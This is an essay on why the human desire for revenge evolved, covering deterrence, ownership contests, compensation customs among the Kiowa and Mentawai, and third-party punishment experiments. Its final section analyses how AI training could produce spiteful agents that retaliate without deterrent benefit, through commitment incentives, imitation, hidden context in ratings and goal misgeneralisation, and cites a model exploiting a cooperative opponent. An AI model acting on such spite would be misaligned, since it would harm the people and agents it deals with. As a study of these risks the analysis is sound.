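Even if the desire for revenge evolved to deter, it need not benefit anyone now. In a city with police, a man who avenges his brother may spend his fertile years in prison. Nor would a benefit today be enough to show that the desire evolved to produce it. Someone known for suing everybody who crosses him may find that his neighbours treat him carefully, but this doesn't show that natural selection gave people a desire to sue. To show that vengefulness evolved to deter, one would also have to show that it is partly inherited and that its benefit came through deterrence rather than through wives, cattle or esteem.

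The reproductive studies have a further problem that better data of the same kind would not solve. Almost all Yanomamö and Waorani men presumably had the desire for revenge, and they differed in how often they acted on it. Hunger has a function, but nobody would test for it by checking whether the people who eat most have the most children. Comparing frequent raiders with occasional ones may show whether a man can have too much of the desire, but not how ancestors who had it fared compared with those who lacked it.

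Still, the hypothesis requires that retaliation change behaviour at least sometimes, and Diamond's students, Molm's pairs and the proposers in ultimatum games all behaved better towards people who could retaliate. There is much less evidence that those who did retaliate were better off for it. Molm's more consistent retaliators were, but they played 250 rounds with the same partner and could not be killed. Outside the laboratory, Chagnon found that avengers had lost about as many kin as their neighbours had.

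## Other explanations of why the desire evolved

Biologists usually infer what a trait evolved to do from how it works. An eye has a lens that focuses light, a retina that responds to it and an iris that opens wider in the dark, and it is hard to explain why selection would have favoured this combination except that it lets animals see. The biologist George Williams set the standard for such arguments in 1966, and McCullough and colleagues follow him in looking for features of revenge that would help it to deter. Because a desire has no visible parts, the relevant features are the facts that strengthen or weaken it.

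A feature of the desire for revenge supports the deterrent hypothesis only if other explanations give less reason to expect it. Greater anger at deliberate harm, for example, would fit a desire that evolved to deter, to protect the group, or to settle accounts between two people who depend on each other. Critics of the deterrent hypothesis therefore need to find factors that affect the desire but have no bearing on deterrence, and its defenders need to find ones that affect the desire and matter only to deterrence.

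### Defending what one holds

Wiegman thinks the urge to retaliate began as a way of settling contests over territory, food and mates. He starts from the war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1974. In the model, two animals want the same thing, and both lose time and energy until one gives up and the other gets it.

If a pasture is worth 4 units and each hour of a contest over it costs each animal 1, no fixed persistence time is stable. If every animal persisted for three hours, each would win half its contests and average −1, whereas one that held out a minute longer would win every time and gain about 1. Persistence times would lengthen until a contest cost more than the pasture was worth, and then an animal that left at once would do best.

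The stable strategy is to persist for a random time that averages four hours, the time it takes an animal to lose as much as the pasture is worth. An opponent then cannot profit by choosing any particular time. Two animals that both follow this strategy fight for two hours on average. Each loses 2 and has an even chance of winning 4, so on average it gains nothing.

Maynard Smith pointed out that the animals would do better to toss a coin, since each would then average 2 without a fight. Animals cannot toss coins, but one has usually reached the pasture first, and the newcomer can treat it as the owner and give way. Each animal is the owner in about half its contests, so each again averages 2. Game theorists call this rule the bourgeois convention.

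If owners never fought, an animal that ignored the convention could take every pasture it wanted, and the convention would break down. Owners must therefore be ready to fight intruders, again for a random time that averages four hours. An intruder that never gives up loses 4 on average to win a pasture worth 4. One that gives up sooner wins less often and loses less, but its average loss still equals its average gain. Wiegman thinks this may be the origin of the idea of payback, since the loss from breaking the convention matches the value of what the intruder was after.

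Wiegman argues that owners could not have acquired this readiness to fight by learning from rewards. Most of the population would have to learn it before animals that broke the rule of giving way to owners suffered any penalty, and those animals could multiply in the meantime. He also argues that the readiness does not exist to protect the owner. Animals could equally have settled on the opposite rule, by which owners give way to newcomers. Newcomers would then have fought any owner that resisted, which would not count as deterring theft. He concludes that the motive evolved to enforce whichever rule a population has, by keeping strategies that break it from spreading.

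This conclusion is less convincing than the model. Animals very rarely follow the opposite rule, and a trait's function depends on what selection favoured, even if it might have favoured something else. Where owners keep their pastures, their readiness to fight keeps intruders off. The model also has a version of the viability problem that Friedman and Singh described. As long as every newcomer gives way, an owner that would never fight does as well as one that would, so the readiness to fight could gradually disappear. Haccou and Glaizot showed in 2002 that, under certain assumptions, it can last if animals sometimes mistake who the owner is.

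Wiegman's evidence comes mainly from animals that keep fighting after they have won. A resident male rat attacks an unfamiliar male that enters his territory, even if the resident has never fought before. The intruder soon takes up defensive postures. A rat that has lost one fight tends to give way sooner in the next, so the resident then has little more to gain from frightening the intruder. Yet if the intruder cannot leave the cage, the attacks may go on for almost an hour. Wiegman thinks they would probably stop sooner if the motive had evolved to deter.

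Experiments on caged animals are a poor test of whether the motive evolved for deterrence, because in the wild an intruder could end the fight by running away. A resident animal that attacks as long as a rival is in sight may be following a simple rule that deters well enough in the wild. Wiegman accepts that evolved motives need not suit their function perfectly.

The model is harder to apply to people. The rat attacks an animal that is still in his territory, but the herder sets off after the thief has gone, and if the thief has eaten the goats by the time he is caught, they have nothing left to contest. Wiegman answers that selection may later have adapted the motive to other uses, including deterrence. So even on his account, deterrence could explain a good deal of human revenge, though not how it began.

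The two accounts differ more clearly about what makes people angry. If the motive began with ownership, a broken expectation should be enough to cause anger. Toddlers expect to keep what they have found and get angry when they can't. Infants get angry when an expected reward does not arrive, although nobody has obviously shown disregard for them. In a 2011 experiment by DeScioli and Wilson, people controlled characters in a virtual world, and those who already held a resource tended to fight for it longer than intruders did, in some cases even when their character was smaller.

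McCullough and colleagues also think expectations matter, but they mean expectations about how much a particular person cares. People don't resent a stranger for not offering them the money in his wallet, and parents put up with tantrums because they don't expect small children to consider them. An infant's anger at a missing reward is harder to explain this way, unless it is a more general anger that helps to overcome obstacles of any kind. Wiegman allows for this, suggesting that the link between frustration and aggression may have existed before it had any social use, and that it became a motive for payback only when selection began to shape it for dealing with others.

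### Settling accounts between two people

Among the Yolngu of Australia, a killing between clans sometimes led to a ceremony called the *makarrata*. Men of the killer's clan ran across a clearing while the victim's clan threw headless spears at them. The killer then ran and faced spears with heads. Finally, his clan danced up to the victim's clan, and one of the victim's clan drove a spear through the killer's thigh. Fitouchi and Singh (2023) argue in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies* that customs like this often serve to end the quarrel so that the two sides can cooperate again.

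Nicolas Baumard and other evolutionary psychologists hold that retributive feelings themselves serve to restore a balance of interests between offender and victim. If a man steals his neighbour's pig, the neighbour has reason to expect further losses. Replacing the pig makes good the loss, and an extra penalty gives the neighbour some assurance about the future. The neighbour will still want revenge if the penalty is too small, and the thief will want revenge if it is too large. A penalty in proportion to the offence therefore benefits both men and the relatives whom a feud would endanger.

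Fitouchi and Singh accept that the desire for revenge seems to have evolved partly because revenge deters, and cite McCullough and colleagues in support. They want to explain how societies develop customs that satisfy the desire without starting a feud. Such customs are only indirect evidence about the desire.

Their most detailed evidence comes from the Kiowa, who hunted bison on the American Plains. In 1935 the anthropologist Richardson asked older Kiowa about offences committed before their people moved to a reservation. Fitouchi and Singh analysed 91 of these, although the article's abstract gives 97. Almost half were cases of adultery or wife-stealing. In about 44% of cases nobody punished the offender, and in the rest the victim or the victim's relatives usually did.

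People outside the dispute were more interested in stopping it. They intervened to separate the parties, mediate or urge peace in 17 of the 23 disputes that became fights, but in only 17 of the 65 that did not. An offender's relatives could also ask a religious specialist to take a peace pipe to the angry party. Anyone who smoked it swore to take no further revenge, and the angry party accepted it in 14 of 17 cases.

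Fitouchi and Singh also expected the Kiowa to prefer compensation to harming the offender, since compensation is less likely to provoke more violence, but the evidence contradicted this. Victims received horses or other valuables after 25% of the offences, whereas after 46% someone made the offender suffer a loss without compensating the victim, by killing him, destroying his property or, more mildly, taking a wife back from a husband who had misbehaved.

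Compensation was much more important among the Mentawai, who farm and keep pigs in the rainforest of Siberut, an island off Sumatra. An offender there owes his victim a fine called *tulou*, which people often describe as a replacement for what he took plus a penalty. Singh and Garfield's *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* covers 444 offences and reports no case in which an outsider punished the offender directly. Nearly 20% of the offences led to no payment. Fitouchi and Singh used 302 of the more reliable cases. In the 42 where they knew the value of the stolen or damaged property, that value accounted for about 27% of the variation in the fines.

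When Mentawai people explained why a fine had been unusually low or high, a quarter of them mentioned kinship, and others mentioned friendship or reciprocity. According to *How justice works in a small-scale society*, a post about the same research, nobody mentioned the concerns of people outside the dispute, with one possible exception. One man demanded an iron cooking wok from someone who had cut down his rattan palm, but received a coconut tree worth about a tenth as much. He concluded that the offender was not interested in friendship.

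Fines work only if the victim knows who the offender is. Another man admitted that he had paid a shaman to teach him sorcery after unknown thieves repeatedly stole his chickens. He could hardly have hoped to restore cooperation with people he could not identify. The desire to harm an offender can therefore persist without any prospect of a settlement, which is easier to explain if the desire did not evolve just to produce settlements.

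Fitouchi and Singh's account predicts that victims will demand less payment from relatives, because relatives have an interest in each other's welfare whether or not the offender pays. The Mentawai did demand less from relatives. So did the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan, who demanded six cattle for adultery but rarely more than one from a close kinsman. Kiowa offenders were more likely to escape both punishment and payment if they were related to the victim by blood, but not if they were related by marriage.

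Zdybel, in *Coexistence of Retribution and Compensation in Early Law*, describes a different pattern, in which groups with little to do with each other take revenge, closer groups accept compensation, and retribution reappears between close kin. The evidence from the Kiowa, Mentawai and Nuer does not fit the claim about close kin. In any case, leniency towards relatives would not distinguish the two theories, since McCullough and colleagues also expect people to forgive those they value.

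### The victim's loss and the offender's gain

*Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society*, published in *Psychological Science* in May 2026, tests the idea on individual judgements instead of customs, in four experiments with 74 Mentawai adults and 600 adults in the United States. The researchers wanted to explain why retributive feelings, if they evolved to deter, do not lead people to choose the punishments that would deter best. They proposed that people want punishment both to compensate the victim and to impose an extra penalty that deters the offender.

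| What participants wanted | If the desire evolved only to deter | If it evolved to restore the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment in the same kind of thing that the victim had lost | No particular reason to expect it, since a fine in any form can deter | Expected |
| Severer punishment when the victim suffered more and the aggressor gained the same | Depends on the version of the theory | Expected |
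| Penalties beyond repayment, higher for intentional and repeated offences | Expected | Expected only if part of the penalty serves to deter |

Repayment in kind is good evidence that people care about compensating victims. It is weaker evidence about revenge, because wanting one's goats back is different from wanting the thief to suffer, though a herder could want both.

The result about the victim's loss looks like evidence against the deterrence explanation. In the simplest theory of deterrence, a penalty only has to outweigh the offender's gain, so a thief who gains 4 units by stealing should need the same punishment whether his victim loses 4 or 12. People who punish him more when the victim loses 12 seem to be thinking of the victim.

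McCullough and colleagues, however, argue that revenge deters by raising the offender's welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight he gives the victim's welfare relative to his own. Imposing a greater loss for the same gain reveals a lower ratio. A thief who makes the herder lose 4 to gain 4 may value the herder's welfare only slightly less than his own, but one who knowingly makes the herder lose 12 to gain 4 must value it at less than a third of his own. This theory therefore also predicts harsher punishment when the loss is greater and the gain is the same.

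The two explanations make different predictions if the thief does not know how much the victim will lose. For example, he might take a goat that looks like any other, when only the herder knows that his baby depends on its milk. The herder loses more, but the thief has shown no more disregard for him. A deterrence theorist could reply that such a loss is more worth preventing. It would be a better test if somebody else made up the loss. If a rich uncle gave the herder two goats, the balance theory would predict a weaker desire to punish, but the deterrence theory would not, because the thief would be as dangerous as before.

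*An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* reports six experiments in which bystanders could compensate a victim, punish the offender or keep their money. They generally preferred compensation to punishment. But a bystander who helps a victim may feel little desire for revenge in the first place.

Other evidence favours deterrence. *Compensate a little, but punish a lot* describes experiments in which participants considered justice complete only if a selfish person who had profited unfairly lost almost everything. Those were also the punishments they thought would make him less likely to be selfish again. The match does not prove that one belief caused the other, since people who consider a punishment just may also assume that it works.

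The effect of repeated offences is the clearest support for deterrence in the 2026 experiments. A second stolen goat is worth no more than the first, so the need to compensate the victim cannot explain a higher penalty for the second theft. The Princeton students ignored the likelihood of another offence, which seems to contradict this. But a past theft is different from a likely future one, and people may blame an offender more for having stolen before without predicting whether he will steal again.

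### Protecting the group

Gintis, who objected that people in laboratories punish strangers without gaining anything by it, has proposed a different explanation. He thinks humans are "strong reciprocators", who cooperate with others and punish those who do not, even when neither they nor their relatives will benefit. Strong reciprocators face the viability problem within their own group, but groups that contain them may outcompete groups that do not.

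Robert Boyd and others have suggested that punishers could avoid losing out within their own group if people also punish those who fail to punish, since this makes it safer to join in the punishment. As Fitouchi and Singh explain, this can sustain almost any custom, including a useless one, so the theory also requires that groups whose customs promote cooperation spread at the expense of the rest. Mathew and Boyd reported that among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, men who desert or show cowardice on raids face sanctions from people who were not their victims. Baumard and Liénard have disputed this evidence.

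The Kiowa provide some support. Outsiders punished or credibly threatened an offender in 7 of the 22 offences that threatened the welfare of the whole tribe, such as murder and treason, but in only 1 of the 69 private disputes. They did so, for example, during the summer gathering and the bison hunt, when military societies had the job of keeping order. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. A study of 333 court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea found no punishment by outsiders. The Nuer treated most killings as a matter for the families involved, although a community would agree to kill someone it suspected of being a ghoul.

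In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (2016), Max Krasnow and colleagues tested the group theory against their own view that people who punish on behalf of strangers are responding to a threat to themselves.

In their first study, 120 people, mostly students in California, played in anonymous groups of three. A "dictator" divided $10 between himself and a recipient. A punisher had $5 of his own, and each dollar he spent removed 20% of what the dictator had kept. To measure how much the dictator valued each of the other two players, the researchers asked him to choose repeatedly between various sums for himself and $20 for one of them. The punisher guessed these choices and earned $0.25 for every correct answer.

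Dictators who gave the recipient less also valued the punisher less (*r* = 0.43), so someone's treatment of a stranger was a useful sign of how he would treat others. Punishers made the same inference, and those who thought the dictator valued them less spent more on punishing him. But their guesses about how he valued the recipient also predicted punishment, and the two sets of guesses were so nearly indistinguishable that the study could not show which mattered.

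The second study, with 400 people online, separated them. For each of three people, a dictator chose whether to give 10 or 50 cents out of $1. Some punishers learned how he had treated two strangers, and the treatment of each stranger affected how much they spent on punishing him. Others learned how he had treated them and one stranger. In this group, the punishers' own treatment accounted for 19% of the variation in punishment and the stranger's for about 3%, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Krasnow and colleagues conclude that once people know how an offender would treat them, they ignore how he treats others.

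"Ignore" is too strong for an experiment with about a hundred people in that condition, each with only 50 cents to spend. Gratitude may also have affected the result. Someone who has just received half a dollar from the dictator may not want to fine him, however badly he treated the stranger, and a group theorist can accept such loyalties. Still, if the desire existed to uphold the rules, one would expect the dictator's treatment of the stranger to make a clearer difference.

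The results also count against a third possibility, that people punish to advertise their own fairness. People whom the dictator had treated well had the best opportunity to do this, since they could punish on a stranger's behalf with no grievance of their own, but they punished little.

The second study does less to separate deterrence from settling accounts, because the balance theory also predicts that a player who has received a fair share, and so has no account to settle, will not punish. The other conditions are more useful, because players who had lost nothing punished a dictator for being mean to strangers, and punished most when both strangers had suffered. If the desire evolved to restore the balance between an offender and his victim, it is not obvious why a third person should pay to punish. If it evolved to protect the avenger, punishing makes sense because the dictator may treat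 him the same way.

### Whether revenge needs a system of its own

One can agree that revenge deters and still doubt that natural selection produced a special system for it. In commentaries on the article by McCullough and colleagues, Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais suggested that people take revenge using abilities that serve many purposes. The herder needs memory to know who robbed him, anger to make him go after the thief and foresight to bring enough food, and he uses all of them for other things. On this view, deterrence could be a useful effect of revenge without being the reason any of these abilities evolved, just as fingers are useful for typing but did not evolve for it.

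In another commentary, Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner say they think emotions can do most of the tracking of relationships that McCullough and colleagues describe. An animal's feelings towards a partner already reflect how often and how well the two have dealt with each other, so it need not store a record of their interactions and recalculate from it. Macaques also retaliate, and some monkeys take revenge on an opponent's relatives. Aureli and Schaffner accept that imposing a loss on the aggressor is a key function of revenge. Their objection concerns the psychological mechanism, and a simple emotion could still have evolved because it deterred aggressors.

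To answer Holbrook and colleagues, a deterrence theorist would need to find a feature of revenge that its general components, such as anger, would not produce anyway. Anger grows with the size of an injury whatever its function, so that pattern is not enough. A wish to be identified as the punisher would be better evidence, because it has no obvious use in overcoming other obstacles, but Molnar and colleagues found no sign of it among strangers.

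Yu, another commentator, argued that revenge serves to relieve the avenger's distress. Accidental harm is a natural way to test this against the deterrence theory, because accidents can distress people as much as deliberate injuries but reveal no disregard for the victim. The Mentawai and American participants wanted higher penalties for intentional offences. This fits the deterrence theory better, but people may also find deliberate harm more distressing.

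A stricter test would relieve the victim's distress, perhaps with good news or a holiday, while leaving the offender just as likely to do it again. If the victim no longer wanted revenge, that would support Yu, but if he wanted it as much as ever, distress could not be the whole explanation.

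## How AI training could copy the desire without its controls

Acting on the desire for revenge at the wrong time was dangerous, whatever the desire evolved to do. Men who chased every thief lost animals and allies, and some lost their lives, so natural selection could have tied the desire to the circumstances in which revenge helped. An AI system trained on human writing and judgements has not been through that selection, and the record of what vengeful people wrote, did and approved of may omit the facts that made a person furious on one occasion and patient on another. The system could therefore become more vengeful than the people it learned from, though it might also learn their restraint.

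### Learning from text, demonstrations and ratings

Developers first train a language model, a program that produces text, to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. To predict how a story about a stolen goat continues, the model must learn something about how people respond to theft. Developers then usually train it to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour they want.

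Ratings are a third source. A person sees two answers and picks the better one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers fit a reward model, which turns many such choices into a numerical score for any answer. They then use reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn more reward, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers can also infer from demonstrations the reward a person seems to have been pursuing. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that several rewards usually fit the same data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons. If a herder beats every neighbour who steals from him, he may want thieves to suffer or want thefts to stop. Researchers could tell which only by seeing whether he still beats a thief when doing so cannot prevent anything.

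### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, call an agent spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The definition covers agents that want to harm everybody, members of a particular group, or those who have wronged them or broken a norm. An agent that punishes only for the expected effects is not spiteful, however severely it punishes. They focus on preferences because they expect agents to preserve their own, so a spiteful preference may outlast other features of a system's behaviour. They also expect spite to make conflict more likely, because an agent that values its rival's losses is less deterred by a fight that would ruin them both, and so has less reason to settle.

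They describe four ways in which training could produce such a preference. One is the commitment device. When agents train against each other, they treat an agent better if they believe it will retaliate even at a loss to itself, so training may favour a real preference for retaliating, as selection may have done in people. Others must still be able to recognise the preference, but that might be easier in training than it was in the Pleistocene, because programs can learn how the others respond if the same few play each other millions of times.

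Training can also reward spite directly. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. If developers keep whichever agent has more points, the one that destroys points wins by 9 to 7. If they instead reward each agent for its own total, destroying points only lowers the agent's own reward. Because selecting the higher scorer rewards harm even without provocation, it would tend to produce a general wish to harm rivals. Revenge would require training that rewarded harm only after a provocation.

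An AI system may instead learn spite by imitating people. If the people in its training demonstrations often retaliate without benefiting, an aim of hurting wrongdoers predicts their behaviour, and training may favour that aim. Other human mistakes could have a similar effect. For example, negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain must be the other's loss, and this belief may lead them to act as if they were spiteful even when they wish nobody harm.

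The remaining route is failed generalisation, where a system learns something useful in training and extends it to cases where it is harmful. Macé and colleagues cite belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment as a possible human example. Such beliefs would have been hard to predict from the pressures that might have made punishment useful.

A toy example shows how excessive punishment could survive training. In Friedman and Singh's prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperator once brings an extra 1, so the threat of losing two rounds of cooperation, worth 1 each, is enough to deter it. Grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other cheats once and then never cooperates again, deters it too. If both threats work, nobody cheats and everyone earns 1 per round, so the mild punisher and the endless one get the same training score.

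The difference between the mild and grim punishers appears only when something goes wrong. After training, one agent may mistake a delayed payment for a refusal to pay. The mild punisher then loses two rounds of cooperation, while the grim one loses all the remaining rounds. A threat is valuable because it works without anyone carrying it out, but that also keeps training from correcting it.

The example depends on nobody ever cheating in training, but reinforcement learning usually involves some trial and error. An agent that occasionally cheats at random would give its partner practice in punishing, and endless punishment would then lower the punisher's score. People had plenty of such practice. The Waorani, for example, carried out their threats often enough to suffer for them, which makes it more puzzling that human revenge is so often excessive.

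Macé and colleagues add that a plain preference for punishing may be simpler than working out which punishments are useful, and that training may find it first. This resembles the argument that revenge takes less effort than calculation. In people, though, the shortcut had to help survival more than it harmed it, while in an AI system it only has to do well on the training cases.

### A missing cue

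Developers build language models mainly from human text and ratings, so the third route applies most directly to these models. Copying people accurately can lead to too much revenge, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a developer collects records of 100 disputes in which one person wronged another. In 90 of them the two people expected to meet again, and the wronged person retaliated in 72 (80%). In the other 10 they did not expect to meet again, and the wronged person retaliated in 3 (30%). The records describe the offence and the response but leave out whether the two expected to meet again. A learner that copies the records as well as it can will retaliate at the overall rate of 75% in both kinds of dispute.

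Nothing looks wrong while the mix of disputes stays the same, because the learner and the people both retaliate 75% of the time. The developer then deploys the system among strangers, where 90% of disputes are one-off. Out of 100 disputes there, people would retaliate in 27 of the 90 one-off disputes and 8 of the other 10, or 35% overall, but the learner still retaliates in 75%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a factor of this kind hidden context, meaning something that affects people's ratings but is not in the information the model receives. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. The chatbot learns to mention the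 grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms the students who depend on the grant.

Standard training on ratings provably ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. When there are only two answers, the one most raters prefer scores higher, and a system that only maximises the score will always give it. If raters prefer retaliation as often as the people in the invented record practise it, which is 75% of the time, the system can end up retaliating every time.

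| Who responds (invented figures) | Will meet again | One-off | Overall, 10% one-off | Overall, 90% one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| Learner that copies people, cue missing | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Learner that maximises the score, cue missing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learner that copies people, cue present | 80% | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| Learner that maximises the score, cue present | 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

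Maximising the score therefore exaggerates whatever pattern the raters showed. Maximising without the cue produces a system that always retaliates, and maximising with it produces one that follows the cue more strictly than people do. Real systems probably fall between copying and maximising, because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from what it learned from text.

A learner that understands why the cue matters would still go wrong without information about the particular case. It would reasonably assume that, as usual, nine in ten disputes are between people who will meet again, and would retaliate 75% of the time. To lower that rate to 35%, it would have to know either whether these two parties will meet again or that it now works mostly among strangers.

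### What ratings leave out

More data would not help a learner that cannot see whether the parties will meet again. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data contain only how often people prefer one answer to another in a given recorded context. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that people prefer answer *A* to answer *B* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). A 75% preference for retaliation corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.1. A million more disputes recorded in the same way would only make that estimate more precise. If the data included whether the parties will meet again, retaliation would have an advantage of about 1.4 where they will and a disadvantage of about 0.8 where they will not.

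Including the cue is still not quite enough if the model is too simple to match all the data. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that, in that case, this method produces the closest fit, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs. In the invented record, errors about neighbours would count nine times as much as errors about strangers. A model limited to one rule for all disputes would therefore learn a slightly softened version of the rule for neighbours.

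Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake. Suppose retaliating leaves a victim 1 unit better off in nine disputes out of ten, but in the tenth it starts a feud that leaves him 20 units worse off. Raters who judge every case correctly will prefer retaliation nine times in ten, although it leaves victims 1.1 units worse off on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that a reward model at best compresses many considerations into a single number. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far worse than the best one reachable from the same starting point.

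A 75% preference for retaliation does not show that raters disagree about revenge. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that very different groups of raters can produce the same figure when they are anonymous and have to choose. Every rater might pick retaliation three times in four. Three-quarters of them might always pick it and a quarter never. Or half might always pick it while the other half have no opinion and choose at random. Two different raters would disagree 37.5% of the time in either of the first two groups, but asking the same people again would distinguish the groups, because raters in the second would always repeat their answers. Letting raters abstain would reveal those with no opinion.

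Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. It addresses differences between raters, but the invented record leaves out a difference between disputes. If some raters always imagine a neighbour and others always imagine a stranger, asking them again would show that they consistently disagree, but not that they disagree about future contact.

### Learning the wrong goal

A system might receive the cue that the blind learner lacks and still fail to use it, because it has learned the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

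*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, a mouse that heads for the corner does almost as well as one that heads for the cheese. Moving the cheese shows which goal the mouse learned. For revenge, the intended goal would be to discourage further offences, and the stand-in, like the corner, would be to hurt whoever committed the last one. Among neighbours, both goals lead to much the same behaviour. Offenders whom nobody can deter would reveal the difference, as moving the cheese does, because an AI that had learned the stand-in would still hurt them.

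Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce the wrong goal when the cases that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. If such cases make up a tenth of the total, an agent with the wrong goal that fails all of them still earns at least nine-tenths of the best possible score. Training that stops within a tenth of the best score may therefore leave that agent unchanged. In two of their three test environments, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training cases distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Earlier researchers had found 2% sufficient in an adapted version of CoinRun, a simple platform game.

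By that standard the invented record, with 10% one-off disputes, is near the borderline. But a small agent in a maze is a poor guide to how much evidence a large language model needs, and the proof covers what could happen but not how likely it is. Revenge is also a harder case than cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is correct in the separating cases, but human raters want some revenge even where it deters nobody, as the men who paid for hidden fines did. Their ratings would therefore partly reward the stand-in. A model that learned to hurt unreachable offenders from those ratings would have generalised correctly from what its raters wanted.

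A system that understands deterrence won't necessarily aim at it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier proof that an agent able to do well under any change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. They point out that the proof takes the agent's goal as given. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that selects only for performance may produce an agent with either goal. Such an agent could predict exactly whom a punishment would deter and still punish people it would not deter.

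Watching an AI in familiar cases would not show whether it had learned the desire for revenge without its controls. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that knows precisely how its treatments affect its usual patients. Two different internal pictures of the disease fit everything the system has done, but they lead to opposite choices for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They also find that observers can more easily rule out a choice when the new circumstances were already common in the old data. A developer who has often watched a system deal with strangers therefore has better grounds for predicting how it will treat them.

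### Why the restraint might be copied too

The invented record leaves out the cue, but human writing seldom does. Novelists mention that the offender was the hero's brother, that the whole village was watching, or that the stranger sailed the next morning. Court reports record whether the parties were neighbours. Training a model to predict such text favours the use of these facts, because they improve its predictions.

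The strength of that reason can be calculated from the invented figures. Developers score a model's predictions by how much the actual text surprises it, measured in bits. A model that predicts retaliation at 75% in every dispute has an average surprise of 0.81 bits. A model that uses the cue, and predicts 80% for some disputes and 30% for the others, averages 0.74. This reduces the surprise about this one question by about 9%, which is tiny compared with everything else the model has to predict. But the reduction recurs in every story about a quarrel, and large models learn many regularities that reduce surprise by less.

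A capable model may also infer a cue that nobody states. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without being told its opponent's strategy. In one game it concluded from the moves that the opponent always cooperated, and its probability of cheating then rose sharply. The model used this ability to exploit a cooperator, but the same ability would let a model recognise that it would never meet someone again.

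A model can also reason explicitly about deterrence, since its training data includes criminology as well as revenge tragedies. It can consider who will learn of a punishment and whether they will change their behaviour, which people seldom do before they retaliate. If it acted on this reasoning, it would show more restraint than the people it learned from, but it would also face the credibility problem that a desire for revenge solves.

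Experiments on human judgement show that people who cite deterrence still sentence according to what they think the offender deserves, and a model trained on their writing might learn to do the same. Reasoning does not necessarily remove the influence of anger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering models towards anger tended to raise the punishments they recommended when they reasoned before answering, but this effect could shrink or reverse when they did not.

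Ratings may also reduce vengefulness because people judge other people's revenge more severely than their own, and because developers usually ask raters to prefer harmless answers. A rater who would slash his own enemy's tyres may mark down a chatbot that recommends it. Zhao and colleagues describe this stage of training as learning which abilities acquired from text to apply to which request. On that view, a model has learned from text how both vengeful and forgiving people behave, and ratings teach it to act like the forgiving ones when a user asks for advice. They would teach it much less about how to act when it is itself in a dispute, for instance as a purchasing agent cheated by a supplier, unless raters saw such cases too.

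### Which assumptions decide the matter

The difference between a model's work and the cases it learned from matters more than how vengeful those cases were. If a share *q* of the new disputes is one-off, people in the invented example retaliate in 80 − 50*q* per cent of them, while the blind learner stays at 75%. The gap is zero when *q* is 10%, as in the record, 20 percentage points when *q* is 50%, and 40 when it is 90%. The same rule might do no harm in a model that negotiates with a company's regular suppliers but would be dangerous in an anonymous market.

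The argument also assumes that people have a restraint worth copying. If they retaliated in 70% of one-off disputes instead of 30%, the blind learner would retaliate 79% of the time and people in a world of strangers 71%, so the missing cue would hardly matter. Defenders of the deterrent function have the most reason to worry about losing the cue, since they think people closely adjust revenge to circumstances. The evidence for that is mixed, and even a perfect copy of the men in Zurich would impose some fines that deter nobody.

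Whether the model receives the cue in use matters, as well as whether the training data contained it. In Macé and colleagues' fourth route and the mouse experiments, the model receives the cue but follows a simpler goal anyway. Which goal it learns depends on the kinds of solution training tends to find, which the proofs about misgeneralisation leave open by design. Macé and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. A system's final goals may grow out of motives it picked up early in training, in which case a crude wish to hurt offenders could persist after the system had learned better. Or they may depend only on what the finished training rewards, in which case later examples of restraint could still replace that wish.

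Finally, a cue such as whether two parties will meet again may mean something different for an AI system. One copy of a shop's customer-service program might deal with a dishonest customer once, while a thousand other copies deal with him and his friends over the following year. In the stories the program learned from, two parties who will never meet again have no reason to retaliate, and this copy will never meet the customer again. But the shop deals with him every week, so refusing to serve him might well deter further dishonesty. Even a model that had copied human restraint perfectly would have to work out which description applied.

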